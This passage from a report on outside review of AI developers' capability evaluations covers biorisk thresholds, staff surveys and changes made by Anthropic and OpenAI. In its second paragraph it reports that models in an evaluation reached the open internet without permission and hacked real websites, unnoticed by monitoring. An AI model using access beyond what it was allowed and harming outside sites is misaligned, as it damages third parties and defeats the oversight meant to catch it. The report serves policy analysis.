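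Two disclosures in that report strengthen the case for outside checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company ran chats with contractors for eleven months without its filters against bioweapons requests. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added danger may have been modest. But Anthropic relied on safeguards because it could no longer show that its models lacked the ability to help with bioweapons, and those chats were missing one of the safeguards.

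The other disclosure was that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. Mowshowitz used this to question the company's confidence that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The failure also bears on AI research, where Anthropic has argued that staff would readily notice an extreme ability in a core area. It is an imperfect comparison, because staff are more likely to notice a highly capable model than a misconfigured network, but it is a reason to have someone else check as well.

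### What reviewers disputed and what developers changed

The reviewers differ most over what a developer should do once its tests can neither show nor exclude a dangerous ability. Ho and Berg were content for Anthropic to take precautions on suspicion. Mowshowitz wants companies to follow their thresholds as written, even when crossing one seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a crossing doesn't count. Mowshowitz would let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a release is pending.

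*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the existing thresholds as red lines and adds warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to a weapon a model has removed. Anthropic had added protections to Mythos 5 although it placed the model below the higher biology threshold, so it was already making decisions in the gap between thresholds without a written rule. Warning levels would make precaution more predictable, but each would need its own tests, and models could pass those quickly, as they did with Google's cyber alert.

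Developers have adopted some of what reviewers asked for, although several of the changes came before the reviews were published and may have had other causes. By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing a numerical bar for each of its biology tests, which addresses much of Stein-Perlman's complaint. Anthropic had switched from scoring a single attempt to scoring the best of about thirty on most of its AI research tasks. Its newer AI research threshold covers a dramatic speedup without full automation, a possibility METR thought the Risk Report had missed. METR had also recommended measures that give earlier warning of faster progress, and Anthropic began publishing the slope of its capability index in April.

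Anthropic did not fix its staff survey the way METR recommended. The next survey, for Mythos Preview, was barely larger, and the company then stopped reporting such surveys. This removed a weak piece of evidence, but a survey with neutral wording that let staff give any percentage would have taken very little effort.

Outside testing in biology has spread unevenly. Before release, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic disclosed no outside biology test of Mythos 5.1. Laboratory trials, the most expensive recommendation, have made the least progress. Ho and Berg suggested in 2025 that developers could run them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, since testing each model that way would cost too much. The largest trial so far dates from summer 2025.
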